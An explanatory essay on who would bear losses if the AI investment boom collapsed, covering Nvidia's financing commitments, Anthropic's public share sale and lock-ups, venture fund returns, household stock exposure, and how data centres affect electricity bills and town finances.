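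The guarantees are only part of Nvidia's support for its customers. As of July, it had agreed to pay smaller cloud companies up to $36 billion for capacity that nobody else rented. It had also signed $20 billion of data centre leases that it expected to hand over to other companies. Together with the original $108.5 billion, these commitments total about $165 billion. Nvidia will not owe all of that at once, and its commitments to the cloud companies shrink as other customers rent the capacity.

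### Is this circular financing?

Critics say Nvidia is repeating Lucent's mistake of financing its own customers. They call this circular financing because the supplier's own money funds part of the demand for its products.

Huang denied that the Ohio deal was circular, according to *Nvidia to provide up to $105 billion guarantee*. Kress conceded in August that "some will call this circular financing", but said the customers had real demand. She said the risk was limited because Nvidia's chips could go to someone else, and that independent lenders judged each of the smaller cloud companies' deals on its merits. This differs from Lucent, which lent the money itself. But a lender that knows Nvidia will cover a shortfall has less reason to check whether the tenant can pay.

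In the six months to July 2026, Nvidia spent $42.4 billion on shares in other companies and had revenue of $177.8 billion. If all the money it invested had come back as chip orders, it would have accounted for 24 per cent of revenue, which is a rough upper limit on how much of Nvidia's revenue could be circular so far. The true share was probably lower, because some of these companies spend much of their money on other things.

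Cuban's claim in October that Nvidia was "subsidizing half the industry" therefore looks too strong. But the share could grow. Kress expected roughly a quarter of Nvidia's business in the following year to come from the AI developers it supports financially. That figure leaves out some of Nvidia's dependence on OpenAI, because Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave also buy Nvidia chips to serve OpenAI.

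Nvidia's November results are good evidence that demand had not already collapsed. Quarterly data centre revenue rose 110 per cent from a year earlier, to $107.6 billion. In the previous quarter, more than half of data centre revenue came from hyperscalers, most of which can pay from their own profits. The results cannot show whether the Ohio guarantee is creating artificial demand, because the first 800 megawatts there are not due until 2028.

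## Anthropic's share sale, venture funds and ordinary shareholders

Losses at some AI companies besides Nvidia would also reach ordinary savers. When Cuban said in July that a bust could "destroy a lot of VCs" but spare most Americans, SpaceX had been public for about five weeks and Anthropic was still private. Anthropic sold shares to the public in November in the largest flotation on record, so ordinary savers now bear some of the risk that he had said would fall on venture funds.

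### How a venture fund makes and loses money

A venture fund collects money from pension funds, university endowments, foundations and rich families, and buys stakes in young companies. It usually has about ten years to sell them and return the proceeds. The firm that runs the fund typically charges around 2 per cent a year and keeps a fifth of any profit. Many of the fund's investments fail, so it depends on a few that return many times their cost.

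Venture funds borrow little, so a crash seldom bankrupts them. Instead, their clients get back less than they put in, the managers earn no share of the profits, and the firm may find no backers for its next fund. A venture firm can take years to disappear this way.

How badly a fund does in a crash depends mostly on the price it paid. Suppose two funds each put $100 million into the same AI company, one at $4 a share and the other at $70. The price reaches $100 and then falls by 70 per cent, to $30.

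| | Early fund | Late fund |
|---|---|---|
| Price paid per share | $4 | $70 |
| Shares bought | 25 million | 1.43 million |
| Value at $100 a share | $2.5 billion | $143 million |
| Value at $30 a share | $750 million | $43 million |
| Result | 7.5 times its money | Loses 57% |

The early fund loses far more on paper, but if it sells at $30 its managers still collect $130 million, a fifth of the profit. After a 70 per cent fall, only funds that paid more than 30 per cent of the peak price have lost money.

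The prices Anthropic's investors paid vary just as widely. Menlo Ventures' stake was worth about 21 times its cost at an expected valuation of $1.4 trillion, according to 金融界's *Anthropic上市在即，多家风投账面回报超10倍！* (2026) ("Anthropic's flotation is near, and several venture firms have paper returns above tenfold"). If that valuation fell 70 per cent, the stake would still be worth more than six times its cost. Investors who put in $65 billion in May 2026, at a valuation of $965 billion, would lose at least 56 per cent.

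Investors put much more money into Anthropic late than early. Dina's *Anthropic IPO leaves Menlo and Lightspeed with $25bn stakes each* (2026) gives the value of Menlo's stake after the flotation, which implies Menlo paid about $1 billion for it. The May round alone raised about 65 times as much. Cuban is therefore probably right about funds that bought in 2026 and wrong about those that bought a few years earlier.

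### How concentrated the funds had become

Investors put $195.6 billion into five companies in the first quarter of 2026, according to PitchBook-NVCA (2026), the American venture industry's standard data report. Five venture firms raised 73.1 per cent of the new money that clients committed to venture funds that quarter. Dominguez (2026), in *Global Venture Funding Hit $698B Through Q3 as Deal Count Fell 23%*, reports that AI companies received a record 82.7 per cent of the $515.8 billion invested in American start-ups up to the end of September.

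Investors from outside the venture industry also supplied some of this money. The Next Web's *Megadeals took 87.5% of US venture dollars* (2026) reports that they took part in deals worth 91.9 per cent of the total value, and that companies' own investment arms took part in deals worth 82.6 per cent. A bust would therefore hurt many investors who are not venture capitalists.

The industry has already come through one such loss. The Next Web reports that shares in private companies that last raised money in 2021, near the top of the previous boom, trade at a median of 59.1 per cent below that year's price. One company from that period, the payments firm Brex, was valued at $12.3 billion at its peak and sold to Capital One for $5.2 billion. Many funds lost heavily on such investments, but the most successful firms grew. In June 2026 Menlo raised $3 billion, its most in 50 years, on the strength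 of its Anthropic stake, according to Dina's *Menlo Ventures $3bn fund* (2026).

Most of the gains from the AI boom are still on paper. Even after SpaceX floated in June, venture investors' holdings were worth more than all the money they had received from past sales and flotations, according to PitchBook-NVCA's next quarterly report. Funds that have not sold before a crash would lose much of that value.

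### Who sold Anthropic's shares, and who had to wait

Anthropic offered 980 million shares at $83 each, or about $81 billion in total. The banks then used their option to buy 147 million more, which raised the total to $93.5 billion. Anthropic announced on 20 November that seven technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, had bought another $26 billion of shares privately at the same price. Some of these companies also sell to Anthropic. Zinner (2026) notes in *Anthropic After the IPO* that Broadcom, which bought about $1 billion of the shares, supplies Anthropic with computing equipment and offers financing to help pay for it.

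Existing owners sold only 2 per cent of the shares in the public offering. The sellers were Anthropic's seven founders, who received about $280 million each, according to Novaknown's *Anthropic's Founders Locked In $280 Million Each Before Trading Opened* (2026). The venture funds sold nothing in the offering. Public investors took on a share of the risk mainly by putting new money into the company, and the early investors' risk stayed almost the same.

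Nearly all of those investors had signed lock-ups, agreements not to sell for a set time, so they could not sell the next day. The table lists the main release dates from the prospectus, as reported by Novaknown and by MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026).

| Date | Shares that owners may sell | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| 19 November | Up to 315 million | Staff and non-founder directors may sell 10% of theirs |
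| 15 December | Up to 303 million | Larger holders may sell their first 1.8% |
| 5 January | Up to 303 million | |
| 19 January | Up to 353 million | |
| 2 February | Up to 353 million | |
| After the 2026 results | 1.7 billion | Employees may sell another 35% |
| About mid-May | Not stated | Founders may sell 29% of theirs |

By early February the public could own about 2.75 billion shares, a fifth of the company. If AI shares collapsed before then, venture funds would still hold most of their stakes and would take most of the loss, as Cuban expected. If the collapse came in 2028, pension and index funds could own those shares instead.

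Buyers have also taken on Anthropic's computing bills. Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026) reports third-quarter revenue of $17 billion and computing commitments of $895.4 billion. At that quarter's pace, the commitments equal about 13 years of revenue. Anthropic can leave some contracts early, including its large one with SpaceX. But if AI came to need far less computing, Anthropic's shareholders could end up paying for data centres the company did not use. They would have little say, because a company owned by the founders has 50.1 per cent of the votes on most questions, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

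### How the shares have traded

Anthropic set aside up to 20 per cent of the offering for ordinary investors, about twice the usual proportion. But investors ordered six times as many shares as were for sale, and many of those who missed out had to pay the market price, which opened at $111.50.

| Date | Share price | Bought at $83 | Bought at $111.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 November, close | About $97 | +17% | −13% |
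| 20 November, close | $88.30 | +6% | −21% |
| 24 November, close | $81.91 | −1% | −27% |
| 3 December, close | $121.04 | +46% | +9% |

Terrats (2026), in *Is Anthropic's IPO a boom or a bust?*, says the flotation shouldn't be judged on two such weeks. They do show that entry price matters as much to the public as to venture funds. Investors who bought SpaceX shares from the company at $135 in June did worse at first. The shares traded at around $115 in late July, soon after Cuban's interview.

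Index funds hold the companies in an index in proportion to each company's size, so they do not choose when to buy. Newly listed companies used to wait months to join the main indexes, but some index providers relaxed their rules before SpaceX floated. The Nasdaq-100 now admits very large companies after 15 trading days. Anthropic joins it on 21 December, according to MarketWatch's *Anthropic is getting fast-tracked into the Nasdaq-100* (2026). MSCI, another index company, was due to add Anthropic on 30 November.

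Funds with more than $800 billion follow the Nasdaq-100. Estimates of how much Anthropic stock they will have to buy vary widely:

- $4.6 billion, from Bloomberg Intelligence, cited in Faisal's *Anthropic Joins the Nasdaq-100* (2026)
- about $6 billion, in Inquisitr's *Anthropic to join Nasdaq-100, with roughly $6 billion in fund buying expected* (2026)
- more than $12 billion, from JPMorgan, cited by Parekh

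Parekh compares the savers in these funds to geese fattened for foie gras, because their funds must buy at any price. The objection is fair, but each saver's exposure would be small. If the funds bought $12 billion of Anthropic shares, the stake would make up 1.5 per cent of their holdings, so someone with $10,000 invested would own $150 of Anthropic and lose $105 if it fell by 70 per cent. Index funds also cannot take over the insiders' risk on their own, because $12 billion buys about 99 million shares at the price of 3 December, a third of what owners may sell from 15 December.

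### Cuban's collar

Anthropic's roughly 5,300 employees reportedly held $232 billion of its shares when it went public (Compton, 2026, *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say*). That is an average of $44 million each, nearly all of it in one company. Cuban was in the same position in 1999, and he recommends that employees of AI companies use a collar, as he did.

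In a collar, a shareholder buys a put, which is the right to sell the shares at a fixed price, and pays for it by selling someone else a call, which is the right to buy them at a higher fixed price. By the usual account, Cuban had 14.6 million Yahoo shares worth about $95 each. His puts let him sell at $85, which guaranteed him about $1.24 billion, and he gave up any gain above $205. Yahoo shares later traded below $20.

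Suppose an employee owns 10,000 shares worth $120 each. She buys one-year puts at $100 for $16 a share and sells one-year calls at $160, also for $16, so the collar costs her nothing at the start.

| Share price after a year | Without a collar | With the collar |
|---|---|---|
| $36 (a 70% fall) | $360,000 | $1,000,000 |
| $100 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| $120 | $1,200,000 | $1,200,000 |
| $160 | $1,600,000 | $1,600,000 |
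| $240 | $2,400,000 | $1,600,000 |

Protection costs more when investors are nervous. If the put costs $24 and the call still brings in $16, she has to pay $80,000 or accept a lower cap on her gains. A very tight collar can also count as a sale under American tax law, which makes the tax due sooner.

Lock-ups are a bigger obstacle, because they normally forbid hedging as well as selling. An Anthropic employee could probably protect only the tenth of her shares she was already free to sell, just when the other nine-tenths were most exposed. The Information reported in November, in *Cerebras' Lockups Hold a Lesson for Anthropic Employees*, that shares in the AI chipmaker Cerebras had fallen sharply in the six months since the company went public, which hurt employees who had held on to them.

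A collar moves the loss to someone else. The bank that sells the put usually protects itself by selling some of the company's shares, and sells more as the price falls. If thousands of employees bought collars at once, the banks' selling could push the price down for shareholders without collars.

### Was the public in a mania?

Cuban thought most people were safe mainly because he saw none of the enthusiasm of the 1990s. The record of flotations largely supports him. More than 400 companies floated in America in 1999, and their shares rose by about 70 per cent on average on the first day, according to Jay Ritter, a finance professor who has tracked flotations for decades. By contrast, The Next Web found in August 2026 that only three of the ten most notable listings since the start of 2025 were trading above their offer price, and that three had lost more than half their value.

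Anthropic's share sale is the best evidence against Cuban's warning. The company first proposed a price of $70 to $78 a share, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026), and demand pushed the price above that range. On the first morning of trading, buyers paid a price that valued the company at more than 50 times its past year's sales. But Anthropic had $17 billion of revenue in a single quarter, whereas many dot-com companies had almost none.

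The hyperscalers' profits also support Cuban's argument. Meta, Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon could write off many data centres and still make money, as the Louisiana example shows for Meta. Their shareholders would lose money, but the companies would still pay their staff, suppliers and lenders. Most of the fibre companies had no other business to fall back on.

### What households stand to lose

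Ordinary Americans are exposed to AI mostly through these large companies. In autumn 2025 JPMorgan counted 30 AI-related companies that made up 44 per cent of the value of the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies. If their share prices halved and the rest stayed level, the index would fall by 22 per cent.

The richest tenth of families would take most of the loss, because they own nearly nine-tenths of the shares that families hold. In the Federal Reserve's 2022 survey of household finances, 58 per cent of families owned shares, including those in retirement accounts, and the median holding among them was $52,000. A family with that holding would lose about $11,000 in a 22 per cent fall. The two-fifths of families without shares would lose nothing directly. On direct losses alone, Cuban's claim about "most people" is defensible.

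Indirect losses are harder to escape, because people who feel poorer spend less. JPMorgan estimated in 2025 that a $5 trillion rise in the value of households' AI shares had raised American spending by $180 billion a year, or 3.6 cents for each dollar gained. Gita Gopinath, until recently the second-in-command of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), calculated that a crash on the scale of the dot-com one would cost American households $20 trillion. If spending responds as strongly to losses as to gains, it would fall by

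$20 trillion × 0.036 = $720 billion a year

or a little over 2 per cent of the American economy. Shops and restaurants would lose customers, and their workers could lose jobs without ever having owned a share. After the dot-com crash, American unemployment rose from about 4 per cent in 2000 to about 6 per cent in 2003.

The falls of autumn 2026 were much smaller. Just after the midterm elections of 3 November, the Nasdaq Composite, an index dominated by technology companies, dropped 5.5 per cent in a day to 24,315, about 12 per cent below its October record. Reuters attributed the fall to worries about financing, returns on AI spending, and whether the Democrats' election victory would slow data centre construction. Chip shares lost a quarter of their value over October and November. After another fall on 4 December, the Nasdaq stood at 24,187, according to Xinhua, almost the same as a month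 earlier. Anthropic had raised more than $90 billion between the two falls, so the first had not stopped investors from putting money into AI.

Official bodies expect a large fall in AI shares to do wider damage. In January 2026 the IMF estimated that even a moderate correction, combined with tighter lending, would cut global growth by about 0.4 percentage points. Andrew Bailey, who chairs the Financial Stability Board, a group of central banks and regulators, warned the G20 in October 2025 that high share prices left markets open to a disorderly fall. In December 2025 the Bank of England, where Bailey is governor, warned that AI companies were becoming more closely tied to lenders and to one another. A fall in their shares could therefore also cause losses on loans, which are more dangerous because a bank or insurer that has lost money on AI may lend less to everyone else.

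## Electricity customers and towns that host data centres

Cuban's list of losers also leaves out people on the same power grid as a data centre. Even if they own no shares, part of their electricity bill may go towards power plants and lines that a utility built for an AI company.

### How an empty data centre raises other people's bills

A utility has to pay for its plants, lines and substations however much electricity it sells. In much of the US, the utility has a local monopoly and a state regulator sets its prices. If the regulator agrees that a new plant was a reasonable investment, customers pay for it over several decades, along with interest and a profit for the utility's shareholders.

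Suppose a utility has fixed costs of $1 billion a year and sells 20 billion kilowatt-hours a year. It builds a $1 billion gas plant for a data centre that expects to use 5 billion kilowatt-hours a year, and the plant adds $100 million to its yearly fixed costs. For simplicity, every customer pays the same fixed charge per kilowatt-hour and pays for fuel separately.

| | Fixed costs a year | Sales (kilowatt-hours) | Fixed charge per kilowatt-hour | Household using 1,000 a month |
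|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the plant | $1 billion | 20 billion | 5.0 cents | $50 |
| The data centre opens | $1.1 billion | 25 billion | 4.4 cents | $44 |
| The data centre never opens | $1.1 billion | 20 billion | 5.5 cents | $55 |

In this example, the household saves $6 a month if the data centre opens and pays $5 a month more if it does not. Other customers break even if the data centre uses 40 per cent of the power requested for it, and benefit if it uses more.

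### Household prices from 2015 to 2024

Researchers at the Electric Power Research Institute, a non-profit funded largely by utilities, looked for this effect in real prices. They concluded in *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* (Watten, Bistline and Blanford, 2026) that each doubling of a state's data centre capacity lowered average household electricity prices by 3.5 per cent, with a margin of error from 1.4 to 12.1 per cent.

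Comparing states directly could mislead, because companies may build data centres where they expect electricity to stay cheap. The researchers therefore needed a factor that attracted data centres but did not otherwise affect electricity prices. They chose the length of interstate highway that a 1947 plan gave each state, because telecom companies laid much of their fibre along those highways and data centres need fibre. They then measured how electricity prices varied with the data centre growth that highway length predicted, allowing for each state's population and economic output.

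The size of the effect is uncertain. The estimate for 2019 to 2024 alone is half as large. The paper measures capacity on a nearly logarithmic scale, so its main estimate strictly implies a fall of about 2.4 per cent for a doubling of capacity, not 3.5.

The result also depends heavily on the highways. The researchers found almost no effect when they just tracked changes within each state. States with long highways tend to be large, and could have cheap electricity for other reasons, such as room for wind farms. The researchers got a similar result after accounting for new wind, solar and gas plants, which partly answers this objection. The consultancy E3's *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (2026) cites a Georgia Tech paper that found a small average price rise in some counties after their first data centre opened. On balance, data centres probably did not raise household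 prices much before 2025, and may have lowered them.

Asa Watten, a researcher at the institute, told Rogelberg that prices could rise if the grid expands for data centres that never appear, because "then your denominator is less than you thought it would be". The last row of the table shows this case. According to the paper, gas turbines and transformers have also become scarce, so new capacity may cost more than old capacity even if the demand does appear.

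### The $6.3 billion bill in PJM

Scarcity has already raised costs in PJM, the largest American power grid, which covers 13 states and Washington, D.C. PJM holds auctions to set what it pays power plant owners to be available in a future year. When capacity is scarce, the price rises for every plant, including those that have run for decades.

PJM's July 2026 auction, for the year starting in June 2028, totalled $16.4 billion. Monitoring Analytics' *Market Monitor Report* (2026) attributes $6.3 billion of that to data centres, and $29.4 billion over the last four auctions. The $6.3 billion figure covers one year and comes from PJM's independent watchdog, but Rogelberg attributed it to PJM and spread it over three years.

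Customers are already paying for the earlier auctions. In the first seven months of 2026, data centres added $10.48 per megawatt-hour to PJM's wholesale price through these auctions, or 9 per cent of the total, according to Utility Dive (2026). For a household using 1,000 kilowatt-hours a month, that is about $10 a month if its supplier passes the cost on evenly. The wholesale price rose by $37 in a year, so the $10.48 accounts for at most 28 per cent of the increase.

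These figures are consistent with the institute's study because its data end in 2024. The first of the four auctions took effect in June 2025, and by July 2026 PJM had failed three times in a row to secure enough supply, according to Carrier Management (2026).

Customers also pay for data centres that do not exist yet, because PJM buys capacity to match its forecasts. The latest forecast included 21,470 megawatts of data centre demand, up from 7,927 three auctions earlier. Some of this demand may never appear, because developers often ask several utilities for power for a single project. RTO Insider quotes a former Google director's estimate that there could be five to ten times as many requests as data centres. Monitoring Analytics wants data centres to buy their capacity in a separate auction.

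A bust would probably lower these charges. Each auction covers one year, so a lower demand forecast would reduce the price at the next one. Many of PJM's power plants belong to independent companies, whose owners would take the loss. Customers have less protection when a utility builds power lines, because they pay for those lines over decades.

### AEP Ohio's minimum bills

AEP Ohio delivers electricity in PJM's territory, but its customers can choose who supplies the power, so its main risk from an empty data centre is unused lines and substations. According to News From The States, the company had signed agreements to connect 4,000 megawatts of data centres in central Ohio by 2030, as much as the whole area used at peak demand in 2023, and developers had proposed another 30,000 megawatts.

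AEP Ohio stopped connecting new data centres while the state regulator decided who should pay. In July 2025 PUCO (2025), the Public Utilities Commission of Ohio, ordered a special tariff to protect other customers from the cost of "underused investments". Microsoft, Amazon and Google had backed a rival proposal. The law firm Vorys and Utility Dive describe the main terms:

- A new data centre larger than 25 megawatts pays for up to 85 per cent of the capacity it reserves, even if it uses less. The previous minimum was 65 per cent.
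- The contract lasts eight years after a start-up period of up to four years, during which the minimum is lower.
- Companies without strong credit ratings or plenty of cash have to provide collateral.
- A customer that leaves early can pay three years of minimum charges instead of the rest of the contract. This option is not available at first, and Data Center Frontier's *Ohio Sets New Precedent* says it begins after eight years.

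Suppose a data centre reserves 100 megawatts, and AEP Ohio charges $10 a month for each kilowatt. The minimum bill is then $850,000 a month, or $10.2 million a year, even if the building is empty. If the owner leaves after eight years of a 12-year contract, it pays $30.6 million instead of the $40.8 million still due. Other customers may have to cover the $10.2 million shortfall, and whatever the lines still cost after year 12, unless someone else takes over the connection.

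### Gas plants for Meta in Louisiana

Entergy Louisiana, which supplies Meta's Hyperion campus, has more to lose than AEP Ohio because it builds power plants as well as lines. In August 2025 the state's regulators voted 4–1 to let it build three gas plants for the campus, according to the Louisiana Public Service Commission's *Minutes from August 20, 2025 Open Session* (2025). The plants have a combined capacity of 2,262 megawatts and are expected to cost $3.2 billion.

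Meta's electricity contract lasts 15 years. According to S&P Global's *Louisiana regulators approve new Entergy infrastructure for $10 bil Meta data center* (2025), the commission's consultants said the contract's minimum bills would cover the full cost of the three plants. Meta owes a termination fee if it ends the contract early. Entergy and the commission's staff tried to make that fee cover the whole project, but Meta did not agree.

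Under the settlement in Entergy Louisiana's *Joint Motion for Approval of Settlement Pursuant to Rule 57* (2025), Entergy must then get as much value as it can from the spare capacity and ask the commission how to use Meta's fee. It is also entitled to "a reasonable opportunity to recover" whatever it prudently spent on construction, so its other customers would probably pay much of any shortfall.

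| | AEP Ohio | Entergy Louisiana |
|---|---|---|
| What the utility builds | Lines and substations | Gas plants, lines and substations |
| Length of contract | Up to 12 years | 15 years |
| Minimum payment | Up to 85% of reserved capacity | Full cost of the three plants, according to staff |
| Fee for leaving early | Three years of minimum charges | Less than the full cost; amount not public |
| Who is likely to pay the rest | Other customers | Other customers |

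Meta could also leave when its contract ends after 15 years. Muller (2025) points out in *Entergy Louisiana gains regulatory approval for massive Meta power project* that this is about half the life of a gas turbine. If Entergy spreads the $3.2 billion evenly over 30 years, customers could still owe $1.6 billion then. Entergy replies that it had already expected to need four new plants between 2041 and 2044, so Meta's three would take their place. One of the commission's consultants thought it possible but unlikely that other customers would end up paying.

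Entergy's argument is reasonable for three plants but harder to accept for ten. In March 2026 Meta agreed to pay for seven more (Blum 2026, *Meta orders 10 gas-fired power plants for its Hyperion AI campus*). Entergy and Meta claim the expansion will save other customers $2.65 billion, while *Meta hides data center info* (Arbaje 2026) argues that it puts more of the risk on those customers. One of the first three plants is already over budget (Hawkins 2026, *Entergy's Meta gas plant costs soar*). The commission is due to vote on the seven new plants on 16 December, though local groups have asked a judge to stop the vote (Hawkins 2026, *Groups ask judge to halt Louisiana PSC vote*).

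### What a town can lose

States and towns often attract data centres by giving up taxes. Louisiana exempts data centre equipment from sales tax for 20 years. The first time Meta filled a 2-gigawatt campus with Nvidia equipment, at the 2025 price of $35 billion per gigawatt, the exemption from the state's 5 per cent sales tax would save it about $3.5 billion. The state might not have collected that money without the exemption, since Meta could have built elsewhere. But if the campus closed early, the state would have given up the tax for fewer years of jobs than it expected.

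Towns that do tax the equipment can come to depend on the revenue. Suppose a town collects $20 million a year in property tax, including $6 million on a data centre's chips and $2 million on the building. If the owner stops replacing the chips, most of the $6 million disappears within about five years, even though the building is still there. The town then has to cut spending by 30 per cent or raise everyone else's taxes by half. If it also borrowed $50 million over 20 years at 4 per cent for roads and water works, it still has to repay $3.7 million a year.

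Loudoun County in Virginia, which has the world's largest cluster of data centres, has had a mild version of this problem. It gets more than a third of its general revenue from them. In early 2021 it found that its tax on computer equipment would bring in about $60 million less than budgeted, even though the industry was still growing.

A town takes less financial risk if the company pays for public works itself. Meta promised more than $200 million for roads, water and other infrastructure around its Hyperion data centre. The parish would still have to maintain them if Meta left, but it would not have to repay the construction cost.

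### Does local opposition protect the builders?

In June 2026 Cuban warned AI companies that public hostility would leave them "far far short of the capacity" they needed (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Everyone agrees that you hate AI*). A month later he wondered whether that hostility was protecting them. Both could be true, because a blocked project hurts a company with customers waiting but saves money for one that would have built too much.

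A Gallup survey found that 71 per cent of Americans oppose AI data centres near them. On 3 November 2026 voters in 10 states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centres, by CNBC's count, and the industry won only one, in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents blocked or delayed at least 75 projects worth about $130 billion in the first quarter of the year, according to Star-Telegram's *Mark Cuban has strong words on AI companies and job losses*.

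That total overstates how much capacity opponents have prevented, because it includes delayed projects and may include duplicates that developers never meant to build. Developers can move others elsewhere. In February 2026, New York legislators proposed a three-year halt to permits for large data centres, but a halt in one state does little to limit national capacity if Ohio and Louisiana welcome the same companies.

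Opponents would have to stop a great deal of construction to prevent a glut. If capacity is set to triple while demand for computing only doubles, they would have to block half of the new data centres. They also choose their targets for reasons such as noise, water and electricity bills, so the data centres they stop may not be the ones that lack customers. Companies whose data centres are already open benefit most, because they face less competition. A developer that has already paid for land and permits loses money.

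AEP Ohio's tariff was better at identifying doubtful projects. Within a few months of the order, requests from data centres had fallen from 30,000 megawatts to about 13,000. Most of the developers behind the other 17,000 megawatts, which local opposition had not blocked, dropped out once they had to commit money.
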